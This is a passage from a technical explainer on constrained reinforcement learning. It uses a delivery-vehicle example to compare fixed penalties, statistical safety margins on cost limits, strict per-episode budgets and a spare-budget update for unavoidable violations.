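A penalty reduces use of the allowance most directly when it also applies to cost within the allowance. Suppose the vehicle with ten trips loses 0.1 in reward for every unit of cost. Taking the shortcut then reduces its reward by 2.5, which is more than the 1 it gains for an ordinary parcel but less than the 4 it gains for an urgent one. The vehicle therefore takes the shortcut only for urgent parcels, in about 40% of episodes. Its average cost per episode falls from 25 to 10, and its average delivery reward falls by about 0.6.

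A learned multiplier wouldn't have this effect, because it falls towards zero when violations stay below the limit. The penalty therefore has to be fixed, and the designer has to decide how much reward justifies a violation. If the penalty is too low, the vehicle still uses its whole budget, and if it is too high, the vehicle never takes the shortcut.

### Setting the limit lower than necessary

A designer who expects an agent to use its whole allowance can set the limit below what is actually acceptable. This margin can also cover errors in measuring how much of the allowance the agent has used.

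Suppose an average cost of up to 25 is acceptable for the vehicle that mixes the shortcut with the safe route. The average of 100 test episodes has a standard error of about 2.5, so the true average may be above the limit even if training brings the measured average down to it. To be about 95% confident that the true average is at most 25, the designer needs to set the limit $1.645\times2.5\approx4.1$ below 25. Each unit of this margin reduces the expected reward by 0.08.

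| Test episodes | Margin | Stated limit | Reward lost, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 20.9 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 22.9 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 24.6 | 0.03 |

This margin is too small if the designer tests many policies and chooses the one with the highest reward among those that pass, because a risky policy can pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 20 policies at once, with 100 test episodes each, the designer needs a margin of about 7.0. Alternatively, the designer can retest the chosen policy on new episodes.

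Measurements can also have systematic error, which more testing won't reduce. If a sensor misses a tenth of all cost, the designer has to reduce the limit by another tenth.

The margin can shrink during training as the agent gathers data. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) start with a large margin and reduce it slowly enough that it still covers the estimation error in each episode (*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*). They prove that total violation, counted without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones, then stays nearly constant however long training continues.

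The tradeoff is slower learning. With $T$ episodes, the method's bound on lost reward grows like $T^{5/6}$, whereas the best bounds the paper lists for other methods grow like $\sqrt{T}$. Those methods' bounds on violation also grow like $\sqrt{T}$. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the bound on lost reward is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for the other methods. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual losses may be much smaller.

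When each episode has a strict budget, even a small safety margin can make the agent perform much worse. Lowering the ten-trip vehicle's budget from 25 to 24, for example, stops it from ever taking the shortcut, even for an urgent parcel. McMahan and Zhu prove that if a designer shrinks the budget so that a policy built for an average limit also meets a strict limit, the resulting policy can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

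### When no safe action exists

Strict designs can be too restrictive, which is the problem allowances were meant to solve. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every run within budget may be too restrictive for some applications. Shields have the same difficulty. Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes that a safe enough alternative always exists, and Yüksel and colleagues let their shield relax its condition when the robot can't move fast enough to meet it. Most of the robot's failures were slightly late arrivals, so the shield in effect allowed small violations.

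Learning makes this harder, because an agent can't know that an unfamiliar action is unsafe until somebody has tried it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) achieves zero violations with high probability, but only if the agent already knows a strictly safe policy. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes a similar assumption, and argues that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that never violates the constraints. But doing nothing can still violate a constraint on distance from people, because somebody can walk up to a parked vehicle.

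Brahmanage and Kumar's budget update suggests a way to tolerate unavoidable violations without also permitting profitable ones. Let $m=\delta-V(s)$ be the part of the budget beyond the lowest cost the agent can expect. Subtracting $V(s')$ from both sides of their update gives

$$m'=m-\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)$$

The agent's spare budget therefore falls only by the extra cost its own choice is expected to add. If somebody steps out from behind a shelf, $V$ rises and the total budget rises with it, so the spare budget doesn't change. If the vehicle takes a shortcut that adds 5 to its expected cost, its spare budget falls by 5, even if it meets nobody. A designer could set the spare budget to zero, so that the vehicle may break the distance rule only when it has no safer option.

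This depends on accurate estimates of $Q$ and $V$. Brahmanage and Kumar learn both from cost data alone, so the pursuit of reward doesn't directly influence them. But if the estimate for a shortcut is too low, taking it uses up too little of the vehicle's allowance, and the vehicle can take it more often than the designer intended.
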